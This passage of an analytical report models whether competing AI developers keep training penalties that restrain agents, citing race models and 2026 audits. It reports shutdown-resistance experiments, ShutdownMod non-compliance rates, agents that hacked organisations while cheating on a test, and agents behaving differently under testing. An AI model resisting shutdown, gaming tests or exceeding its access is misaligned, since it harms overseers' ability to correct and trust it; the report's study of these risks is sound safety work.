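This loss is a drawback only where the agent could legitimately have extended its run. If a manager decides when the office agent stops, DReST reduces the agent's capability only within each run. The manager can also grant more time, which the agent will use as well as it can. The loss is greater for an agent that is allowed to decide for itself to keep going, such as a research agent that can start another round of experiments.

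Cullen and colleagues tested DReST on language models and measured how much it reduced attempts to influence shutdown. Their results don't show how much worse the models would do at ordinary work.

A developer may also be able to use an instruction in the prompt instead of a penalty. Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, a plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but resistance was still 72% in Grok 4. If an instruction is enough, it reduces capability by practically nothing, and competition gives nobody a reason to remove it. But those models were solving a short list of mathematics problems and had little to gain by continuing. An instruction may also work less well after heavy training on outcomes.

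### What developers do with the savings

A cheaper penalty is more likely to survive competition, but the danger may not fall by as much as the penalty's effect suggests, because a developer can use the savings to make a more capable agent. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a way to calculate this. They build on earlier work by Trager and colleagues (2021) on the trade-off between safety and performance, and they ask how the price of computing power affects it. Each developer buys compute and divides it between the two aims:

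performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety odds = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety odds of 4 mean that the developer avoids a disaster four times out of five. A and B measure how much a given amount of compute achieves, α and β measure how quickly each aim improves with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. The exponent α is unrelated to the length penalty's strength. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

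If developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is larger than α/β. When every developer doubles its compute for both safety and capability, the safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, that factor is 0.84, so every developer becomes more capable and less safe.

The same formulas can show what happens when safety becomes cheaper. Suppose two identical developers compete for a prize of 100, and either can cause a disaster that costs each of them 50. Let α and β be 0.5 and θ be 1, and let a better impact penalty double A from 2 to 4, so that the same spending gives twice the odds of a safe outcome.

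| | Each spends on performance | Each spends on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1.6 | 6.4 | 36% |
| After it, with spending unchanged | 1.6 | 6.4 | 21% |
| After it, at the new equilibrium | 3.2 | 5.6 | 29% |

The improvement could have removed 15 percentage points of risk, but it removes only about 7. A stronger agent now adds less danger and the prize is more likely to survive, so both developers double their spending on performance and neither gains an advantage.

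The risk still falls in this example, but it could rise if people also gave the safer agent more to do. Jensen and colleagues mention a self-driving mode that a manufacturer could enable on city streets as well as highways. On TerminalBench, the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, so a customer who responded by running six times as many tasks would have 3.96 violations, slightly more than the original 3.71.

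In the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' race, each developer's underlying capability is fixed and the only choice is how much restraint to keep. A lower k, meaning that penalties remove less capability, can therefore only help. If developers can also choose how powerful to make their agents and how widely to deploy them, they may keep penalties that remove little capability while the total danger falls only a little.

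### From benchmark points to the 2% threshold

The 2% threshold applies to k/M, so a developer needs to measure the capability loss (k) and the spread between rivals (M) on the same scale. Benchmark scores are a poor scale for this. The loss of 0.8 points on LiveCodeBench is 2% of the spread if rivals' scores could differ by 40 points, but 4% if they could differ by only 20. The result also depends on the benchmark. Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered the score on MATH500 by nearly 27 points but caused no loss on AIME.

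The cost of regaining a lost point also differs between models. Xiaomi's Pro gained 14.2 points on DeepSWE from $2.6 million of reinforcement learning, or about $183,000 a point. Flash gained 17 points from $900,000, or about $53,000 a point. If a penalty lowered each model's score by one point, Flash could regain it for less than a third of what Pro would need to spend, as long as further training kept raising scores at the same rate. A lost point affects the race only if it would change which agent customers choose.

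Even so, some of the measured losses are far enough from the threshold to classify. A moderate budget penalty passes at any spread if it doesn't reduce capability, and in most of these tests it didn't. If it did, a developer would have little reason to keep it, because it prevents so little danger that they would hardly accept even a 1% loss for it. The strongest version that Li and colleagues tried fails, because its 4.7-point loss on AIME would be 2% of the spread only if the spread were 235 points, and the maximum score is 100.

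The capability loss from banning plainly destructive commands may well be acceptable. Xiaomi's experience and Li and Shi's results on simpler tasks suggest that the loss is small, but the TerminalBench result is too imprecise to confirm this. The loss from the airline rules is clearly too large, at 15 points on a 100-point scale.

DReST passes if people decide how long the agent runs and the agent does as well within each run as it did in the gridworlds. If the agent can extend its own work, DReST passes only if tasks it could prolong are rare. Suppose rivals' scores could differ by 40 points, so a developer can accept losing at most 0.8 points overall. If an agent normally scores 60 and loses a quarter of that on each task it could have prolonged, it loses 15 points on each one, so those tasks could make up only about 5% of its work.

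## What rivals can see of each other's training

A developer can measure what its own penalties cost, but it may not know whether its rivals still use theirs. The race models disagree about whether more knowledge would help, partly because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A developer might learn about:

- a rival's capability, meaning how good its agents are or could soon be
- the unreleased models that a rival has built and uses internally
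- a rival's training practice, including whether it still applies the restraint penalties and how heavily it weights them
- the behaviour of a rival's released agents, such as how often they delete files or ignore a request to stop.

Armstrong and colleagues analyse what happens when teams know each other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how soon a firm must find out about a rival's unreleased models. Neither analysis treats training practice separately.

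The two payoff tables for developers A and B give a rough idea of how valuable it would be to see a rival's training practice. If a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by 200, A does best by matching B's choice. If A can see that choice before making its own, B expects 50 from keeping the penalties and 10 from dropping them, so both keep them, and neither has to trust the other. If a disaster lowers each payoff by only 50, seeing B's choice changes nothing, because A gains by dropping the penalties whatever B does.

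### When developers know who is ahead

In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race described earlier, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information).

Both cases can be applied to the penalties by measuring capability from the bottom of its range, in multiples of k. A developer's score is then x − s, where x is its capability, from 0 to M/k, and s is its restraint level. As in the original model, a winner with no restraint is certain to cause a disaster.

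Take two developers with private information. A more capable developer is more likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose by cutting restraint. Let s′ be the rate at which restraint rises with capability. A developer that cuts its restraint by ε overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by less than ε/(1 − s′), because a rival's score rises by only 1 − s′ for each unit of capability. Winning instead of losing is worth se. In return, the developer runs an extra risk of ε whenever it would have won without the cut, which happens with probability x ÷ (M/k). The gain and the loss are equal when

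se/(1 − s′) = x, which gives s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 1, a developer keeps half its restraint if its capability is one k above the bottom of the range, and all of it from two k upwards. (With n developers, 1 + e becomes 1 + e(n − 1).)

With public information, restraint depends on the leader's lead, Δ. Suppose the leader keeps restraint s. The laggard can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so its own success would then be worth slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The laggard therefore accepts defeat as long as

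s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader keeps as much restraint as it can without provoking the laggard. That amount is Δ/e, capped at 1, so it is zero when the two developers are equally capable.

The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all possible winners. For two developers with e = 1, it is (4/3)(k/M)² with private information, if k/M is at most 0.5. With public information, it is k/M − (1/3)(k/M)², if k/M is at most 1.

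| k/M | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Developers that know nothing about capability all have an even chance of winning, so none is desperate. When each knows only its own capability (private information), the weak ones take risks, but a weak developer wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes much less likely as the range of capabilities widens. When they also know each other's capability (public information), a close race is dangerous even between two very capable developers. If keeping the penalties sets a developer back by 2% of the capability range, the chance of disaster is about 0.05% with private information and 2% with public information.

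Lower enmity can reverse this order. At k/M = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. This is because a laggard that knows it is behind gives up more readily when it places some value on a rival's success. At k/M = 0.5, private information is safer again, with a 19% chance of disaster compared with 23% for public information.

The results also depend on how dangerous an unrestrained agent is. The calculation here goes beyond the paper by setting the added risk, h, to 10% instead of 100%. With e = 1, a leader that knows it is ahead by more than k cannot lose, so it keeps all its penalties however small the danger. A leader with a smaller lead keeps as much restraint as it can while still beating a rival that has dropped all its penalties. These choices are the same as before, so the risk with public information is a tenth of the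 earlier figure. With private information, a developer drops all its penalties unless its capability is more than k(1 − h)/h, which is 9k here.

| k/M, with h = 10% | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 4.2% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

In most rows, public information is now the safest case. A developer with a comfortable lead keeps its penalties if it knows about the lead, but otherwise drops them in case a rival is close. Keeping developers uninformed is safest only in the last row, where the penalties are such a small handicap that an uninformed developer keeps them. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies less to office agents than to a technology that is almost certain to cause a disaster without precautions.

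### How late a rival can find out

Teams in that race choose once, so what they know affects only how hard they compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also respond to what they learn, so the threat of a race can keep them pacing if they notice in time when one of them stops.

To find out how much time they have, Fudenberg and Koh hide each firm's new capability from its rival for a fixed lag, L, until deployment. A firm that speeds up gains in two stages. For a time L, its rival keeps pacing. The rival then races too, but the first firm keeps a permanent lead of (1 − g)L. With a constant hazard λ, and counting from the moment the faster development reaches the market, this is worth

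B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)t) dt + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ from L to ∞ of e^(−(r − α + β + λ)t) dt

for every unit of current profit. Pacing is worth P, as before. The longest lag that still allows pacing, L*, is the one at which B(L) = P.

With the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), P is 0.4 and the formula simplifies to

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

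At a hazard of 0.9, this is 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L). It equals 0.4 when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, so L* is 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, it is 0.4762 − 0.0916 × e^(−2.1L), which equals 0.4 when e^(−2.1L) is 0.832, so L* is 0.09.

If one unit of time is ten years, the firms have about six years to notice that a rival has sped up at the higher hazard and ten and a half months at the lower one. If the whole model ran fast enough for racing to double profits every year, those lags would shrink to ten and a half months and less than seven weeks. No lag is short enough to deter a firm from speeding up when the hazard is below 0.5, while at 1 or above a firm would not want to speed up even if its rival never found out.

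With g at 0.95, as in the earlier restraint penalties example, and a hazard of 0.07 (about 0.7% a year), L* is 0.25, or two and a half years. A rival may never learn that a developer has changed its reward function, even though two and a half years seems like plenty of time to find out. With an infinite lag, joint restraint survives only if the hazard is at least 0.1, or about 1% a year. A developer that estimates the hazard at 0.7% a year would therefore keep its penalties if it could observe its rival, but drop them if no developer could observe another.

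The lag for unreleased models is already several months at one company. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a study of Anthropic that covers three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training the earliest in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That lag of more than three months is acceptable in the slow example at a hazard of 0.6, but too long in the fast one.

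Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model creates no danger before deployment. Recent incidents contradict this assumption. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Rivals can therefore face a risk from a model they have not heard of.

### When the more capable developer can lose

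Between these results stands a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states choose their safety levels once, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. Its chance is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is close to zero, luck decides almost everything. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

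Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that private information is never safer than no information. Whether private or public information is safer depends on m. In their main example, with e at 0.9 and a capability range 1.44 times the cost of complete safety, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. An m of 6 describes an extremely decisive race. If two states start level and one drops all its safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 99.8%. In the moratorium model described earlier, racing alone raised that chance only to about 82%, equivalent to an m of 1.5.

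Adding luck to the outcome restores the most restraint where public information did the most harm, which is when two developers know they are close. If the higher score always wins, a small cut in restraint can decide the race between them. If the result is partly luck, the same cut improves a developer's odds only slightly, so both restore restraint quickly as luck plays a larger role. With private information, the average gap between winner and loser is larger and a small change in luck matters less, so restraint recovers more slowly.

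Like Fudenberg and Koh, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can reduce danger, but their model doesn't include retaliation. Openness helps because a state that knows it is far behind competes less hard, which lets the leader be careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples that fit this account. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, and the United States, believing it was behind, built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. An accurate public count might have calmed that race. The Sputnik launch, also in 1957, intensified competition by showing the Americans that they were in a close race, and they launched their own satellite four months later. But the examples include only one case for each combination of how much rivals know and how far apart they are, and other causes could explain any of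 these cases.

They also let the loser's precautions affect the danger, which suits a market where several companies sell agents. Overall safety becomes a weighted average of the two sides' levels. If both count equally, e is 1 and nobody knows any capability, each side chooses half as much safety as before, because a cut now does only half the damage when the side that made it wins. In the earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' race, the same change made developers more careful or left them as they were, because each developer's danger counted in full. Adding the dangers seems more realistic for agents than averaging safety, since one company's careful training doesn't reduce the harm from another's.

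### What developers and auditors publish

Developers publish a document called a system card with most major models. It can give rivals test results and sometimes an estimate of how fast the company is progressing, but usually only for models about to be released. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's later figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks that someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that the underlying pace had not changed.

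A system card could reveal a dropped penalty only if the developer normally described its penalties. Xiaomi, for example, published the formula for its length penalty. If its next report omitted the formula, rivals might suspect a change, but the company might just have become more secretive. Rivals also couldn't check whether Xiaomi had used the published formula, or what weight it had given the penalty.

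Outsiders have reason to be wary of what companies conclude about themselves. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey with a small sample. According to METR, much of the other evidence was not public either, including the company's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

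Outside auditors can see more than rivals can. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Such audits can shorten the lag before outsiders learn about unreleased models. But auditors can detect a dropped safety penalty only if they also see how the company trained the model, because an agent's reasoning on a test may not show which penalties it was trained with.

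METR's later study of Anthropic looked more closely at training, but readers learned few details. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data on training and computing power and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

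His argument applies much less to the restraint penalties. A rival could copy Anthropic's methods for speeding up research if it learned them, but it would get no such help from learning that Anthropic still penalises destructive commands. An auditor could confirm that a developer had kept its penalties without publishing anything about the developer's capability. Developers that would keep their penalties as long as others did would find this confirmation more useful than most of what companies now disclose.

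### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company, is the arrangement most likely to reveal a dropped penalty directly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators would make pacing easier by telling rivals about internal progress before deployment. Evaluators could also tell rivals about training practices if their access covered them and they could publish what they found.

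At Anthropic, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, but not the reward function. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about its practices, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, conducts a narrower review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

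OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The four assessors can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

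Apollo's work comes closest to checking whether a developer has kept a penalty. Six of its researchers will spend four months testing four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training did not give them an incentive to subvert their developers. They will also see records of how OpenAI intervened in training. An agent that earned more reward by avoiding being stopped would have such an incentive, so Apollo could well discover that OpenAI had dropped an interruption penalty. A missing impact penalty would be easier to overlook, since an agent that carelessly deletes a colleague's booking is not subverting anyone. The claim does not cover budget penalties.

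Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had set a penalty's weight to zero and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo would need to find the change in the code or training records before publishing it. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm a finding, so rivals would at least know that something was missing.

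A developer could also keep its penalties during the evaluators' four-month visit and drop them from the next training run. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the lag lasts until somebody publishes the next finding, so evaluators would need to stay or return often.

Rivals must also believe the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. One of these evaluators is Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and an open letter from evaluators argued against such commercial ties. METR is better placed to win rivals' trust because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could apply the same test of training practice to each. That would still leave out Google, Meta and xAI, which have committed to an external auditor under the White House Accord.

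### OpenAI's perplexity scores

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposes a shared measure of capability that developers could publish before a release. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of

−ln(probability of the token that actually came next)

over text that the model did not see in training. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model at about 0.76. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

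Pachocki expects further major capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

The measure could shorten the lag for unreleased models. Scores are hard to compare because OpenAI reports them on its own internal code and developers divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the test data. The score puts MAI-2 Base close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, such news would be dangerous because developers show the least restraint when they know they are level.

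Perplexity also leaves out most of what happens after a model learns to predict text. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them. Almost all of that progress came from later training and from models that reason step by step.

### Tests of behaviour as evidence of training

A company that cannot see how a rival trains its agents can still buy those agents and test them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test how agents respond to interruption. The test cuts off a recording of an agent at work and inserts a request to stop, such as a direct order or a notice that the task has been cancelled. The agent under test reads the recording as its own history and responds. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital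 signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

The result is a non-compliance rate, the share of responses in which the agent postpones, refuses or carries on with the task. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, 63,000 tests in all. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks and from real developers' conversations. Outside judges found the conversations harder to recognise as tests, which matters because an agent might behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

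A model's non-compliance rate is weak evidence of how it was trained because the rate depends heavily on the setting. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on one benchmark and 11.7% on a second, with the same training. On the second benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied when it could check signatures but failed to comply 23% of the time when it couldn't. A rival could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the reward function.

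A low rate does not show that a developer kept its interruption penalty, either. Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files and data, so some agents may comply because they stop for almost anyone. The test also starts only when a request arrives, so it would miss an office agent that had avoided a five o'clock stop by changing the setting an hour earlier.

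Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research sees the same limitation in evaluations generally. He told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that a test's results apply much beyond its specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Behaviour may be more informative about impact penalties. In Li and Shi's TerminalBench experiment, the penalty reduced violations by more than three times the normal variation between a single training run with it and a single run without it, so an observer could usually tell the two agents apart. But the observer would be comparing copies of one small model on the same tasks. Two companies' agents differ in many other ways, and a company that dropped the penalty could add a filter to the finished product to block destructive commands.

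A sudden change between two versions of the same company's agent is stronger evidence of a dropped penalty than a difference between two companies' agents. Embedded evaluators could get better evidence by testing a model just before and just after the stage of training in which the penalty should apply. If the model's behavior didn't change, they would know to check the penalty's weight. A rival can look for a dropped budget penalty by counting tokens and tool calls, but a rise might only mean that the new agent attempts harder work.

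Uncertain evidence becomes expensive when developers rely on a threat to race. Suppose two of Fudenberg and Koh's firms both pace, but false alarms arrive at rate q and each one sets off a permanent race. Pacing is then worth

(1 + qR) ÷ (r − g(α − β) + q)

where R is the value of racing. This calculation is not in their paper. At a hazard of 0.9, with r = 3 and the other values as before, one false alarm every ten years on average leaves 71% of the benefit of pacing over racing. One a year leaves only 20%. The firms could respond more mildly, for instance by dropping their penalties for a single training run, but a milder response would also do less to deter a rival that really had dropped its own.

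## Whether the market rewards restrained agents

Customers see more of an agent's behavior than rival developers do, because it works on their own files, accounts and calendars. If an office agent deletes a colleague's booking, runs up a large bill or keeps working after a manager tells it to stop, the customer can switch to a different agent. A developer that dropped its restraint penalties would then lose sales, so competition would give developers a reason to keep them.

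Dario Amodei has long held a version of this view. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his argument to Fortune that businesses want models that are "easily controlled and understood". TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes his hope that the way Anthropic competes will start a "race to the top" on safety. In his essay of November 2026, which thezvi quotes, Amodei says Anthropic uses "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices, but his main example is recruitment. New employees tell the companies they turned down that a safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He says customers only sometimes have a similar effect.

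### How often customers must find out

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can lose sales for cutting corners. In each round, two developers choose SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves v times as fast. Customers spend b, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. With probability p, an unsafe developer's shortcuts are discovered and it earns nothing in that round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game and explains that customers avoid the exposed product because of safety concerns.

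To apply the game to agent training, let SAFE mean keeping the restraint penalties. If the rival is safe, a safe developer earns b/2 − c and an unsafe one earns (1 − p) × vb/(v + 1) on average. Keeping the penalties therefore pays when

p ≥ 1 − (b/2 − c)(v + 1)/(vb).

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5. A safe developer then earns 1, and an unsafe one would earn 2.4 if nobody noticed, so customers have to find out at least 58% of the time. If c is 0.1, the safe developer earns 1.9 and 21% is enough. (With p at zero, the payoffs are the ones that participants faced in Fernández Domingos and Han's online experiment.)

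The required rate is lower when the rival is unsafe, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever customers catch the rival. The table applies the paper's payoffs to both cases, with b = 4.

| Cost of safety (c) | Speed of an unsafe developer (v) | Detection needed if the rival is safe | Detection needed if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 58% | 43% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 51% | 37% |
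| 0.1 | 1.5 | 21% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 7.3% | 6.8% |

A cost of 1 would take half the revenue of a developer that shares the market equally, which seems far too much for a few terms in a reward function. The last row probably fits low-cost penalties best, and developers keep such penalties if customers notice careless agents even one time in ten.

This assumes that customers who find out stop paying altogether. If they withdraw only half their spending, the detection rate needed against a safe rival doubles. At c = 0.1 and v = 1.5 it becomes 42%, and at c = 1 even certain detection is not enough. Han and colleagues also consider a developer that loses its sales in every later round once customers catch it. This lowers the detection rate needed, and in a long race the result is the same as if customers always found out.

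### The prize for finishing first

The game also has an ending. Development takes W rounds at the safe speed, and the first developer to finish wins a prize B. A developer that always chooses UNSAFE has a probability ρ of a setback that costs it everything. On average per round, keeping the penalties against a safe rival pays when

B/(2W) + b/2 − c ≥ (1 − ρ) × [vB/W + (1 − p) × vb/(v + 1)].

A higher detection rate, p, reduces an unsafe developer's sales but not its prize. Customers who find out stop buying for a round, but the developer still finishes first. In one of the paper's main settings, the prize, B, is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 a round, while customers spend only 4 a round. A developer would then keep its penalties only if dropping them brought at least a 66.5% chance of ruin. If customers always found out, that threshold would fall to 66%.

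If an unsafe developer runs no risk of its own, even certain detection is too weak to deter it once the prize exceeds a quarter of what customers would spend during a safe race. With c at 0.1 and v at 1.05, the limit rises to about 86% of that spending. Customers have much more influence in a long race. If W is a million, the prize adds only 0.01 a round, and a 10% risk of ruin lowers the required detection rate from 59% to 54%.

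Han and colleagues then ask which behaviour spreads when developers copy whoever earns more. In a short race with v at 1.5, developers would all do better by being safe once the risk of ruin exceeds 33%, but safety spreads only above 78%. They call the range between these a dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Below 33% they expect regulation to do harm, because it would delay the prize. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out bystanders. Their measure therefore gives no reason to tolerate an agent that mostly harms people outside the race.

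In the same simulations, how well the threats between rivals discussed earlier work depends on how often customers find out that a developer has been unsafe. In long races where customers seldom find out, a developer that copies its rival's last choice does better against unsafe rivals than one that is always safe. Where customers often find out, the always-safe developer does better because it gains the sales its rivals lose.

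Cimpeanu and colleagues offer some support for a race to the top. They place developers on networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour becomes less common in almost every setting they try. A regular grid, in which every developer has the same number of competitors, barely changes the results. A few well-connected developers can therefore influence the rest. However, developers in the model copy those who are more successful, so a prominent company's restraint spreads only if the company also earns more.

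It is hard to say whether today's race is short or long in this sense. Developers already earn large sums from sales, which should give customers some power. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares, as describing a race for a large prize. On his reading, the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has less reason to worry about one bad quarter of sales.

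### Harm that buyers do not see

The detection rate depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a customer gives its agent 1,000 tasks in a round. If the agent wipes a needed directory once in every 1,000 tasks, the customer has a 63% chance of seeing it. If the agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, that chance is only 0.1%, far below every threshold in the table. Ten thousand such customers would see about ten disasters between them, so news reports could raise the detection rate. But readers would have to learn which agent caused the damage and care enough to switch.

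Buyers have even less reason to act when the victim is somebody else. If the office agent floods a supplier with messages, the buyer may never hear about the problem, and a less restrained agent may get the buyer a faster answer. So the market rewards an impact penalty most when the damage falls on the buyer. Buyers also have a direct reason to want an interruption penalty if they often stop their agents, but not if the danger is a rare attempt to escape control.

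Publicity about serious incidents may not reward the careful developer either. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation. In Han and colleagues' game, a safe developer gains all the sales that an exposed rival loses. With c at 1 and v at 1.5, a 43% detection rate is then enough to make it worthwhile to be safe against an unsafe rival. If customers instead stopped buying from both developers when the rival was exposed, no detection rate would be enough.

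Insurance could in principle make buyers pay for rare harm to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer's agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $5,000 a year. If the penalties prevented 80% of it, an insurer could lower the premium by $4,000. For a customer that spends $1 million a year on agents, that saves 0.4% of the spending, which a small difference in capability or price could easily outweigh. There seems to be no public evidence yet that insurers charge less for agents trained with restraint penalties.

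Liability puts the cost of harm directly on the developer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors people could sue it over harm its models cause. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning, that the company may have to withdraw or retrain released models "at significant expense". Both risks give a developer some reason to train restraint in from the start. But a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how large the cost is, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong.

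### What customers did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of whether buyers care about harm to outsiders. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones. In July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face described earlier, and Anthropic disclosed that its systems had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google reported similar break-ins in August and September.

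Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A strong customer reaction to the break-ins should have hurt sales in that period, but thezvi attributes the slowdown to models that people disliked, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, customers' objections to a data policy and perhaps the season, and does not mention the break-ins. Anthropic also did worse than OpenAI, even though OpenAI's agents had caused the best-known incident.

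The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that revenue from each of Anthropic's five largest customers reached a record in the third quarter. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, so many of them could have cut back quickly.

This is evidence against a strong market response, but all four developers had incidents, so a customer that wanted to punish one of them had few alternatives. The break-ins also mostly happened during tests, and a company might reasonably expect its own office agent to behave better. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without the break-ins.

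A dispute over data retention shows more clearly how buyers react when a safeguard inconveniences them. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to help detect cyberattacks. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company acknowledged this would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers objected. In August, OpenAI announced an option that kept no data, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

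Anthropic then developed a compromise with more than 100 customers and released an early version in November. Businesses still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Software periodically scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the data and the customer decides how to respond. Pragya notes in *Anthropic data retention policy changed* that Anthropic doesn't charge businesses for the system and that the June policy still applies to everyone else.

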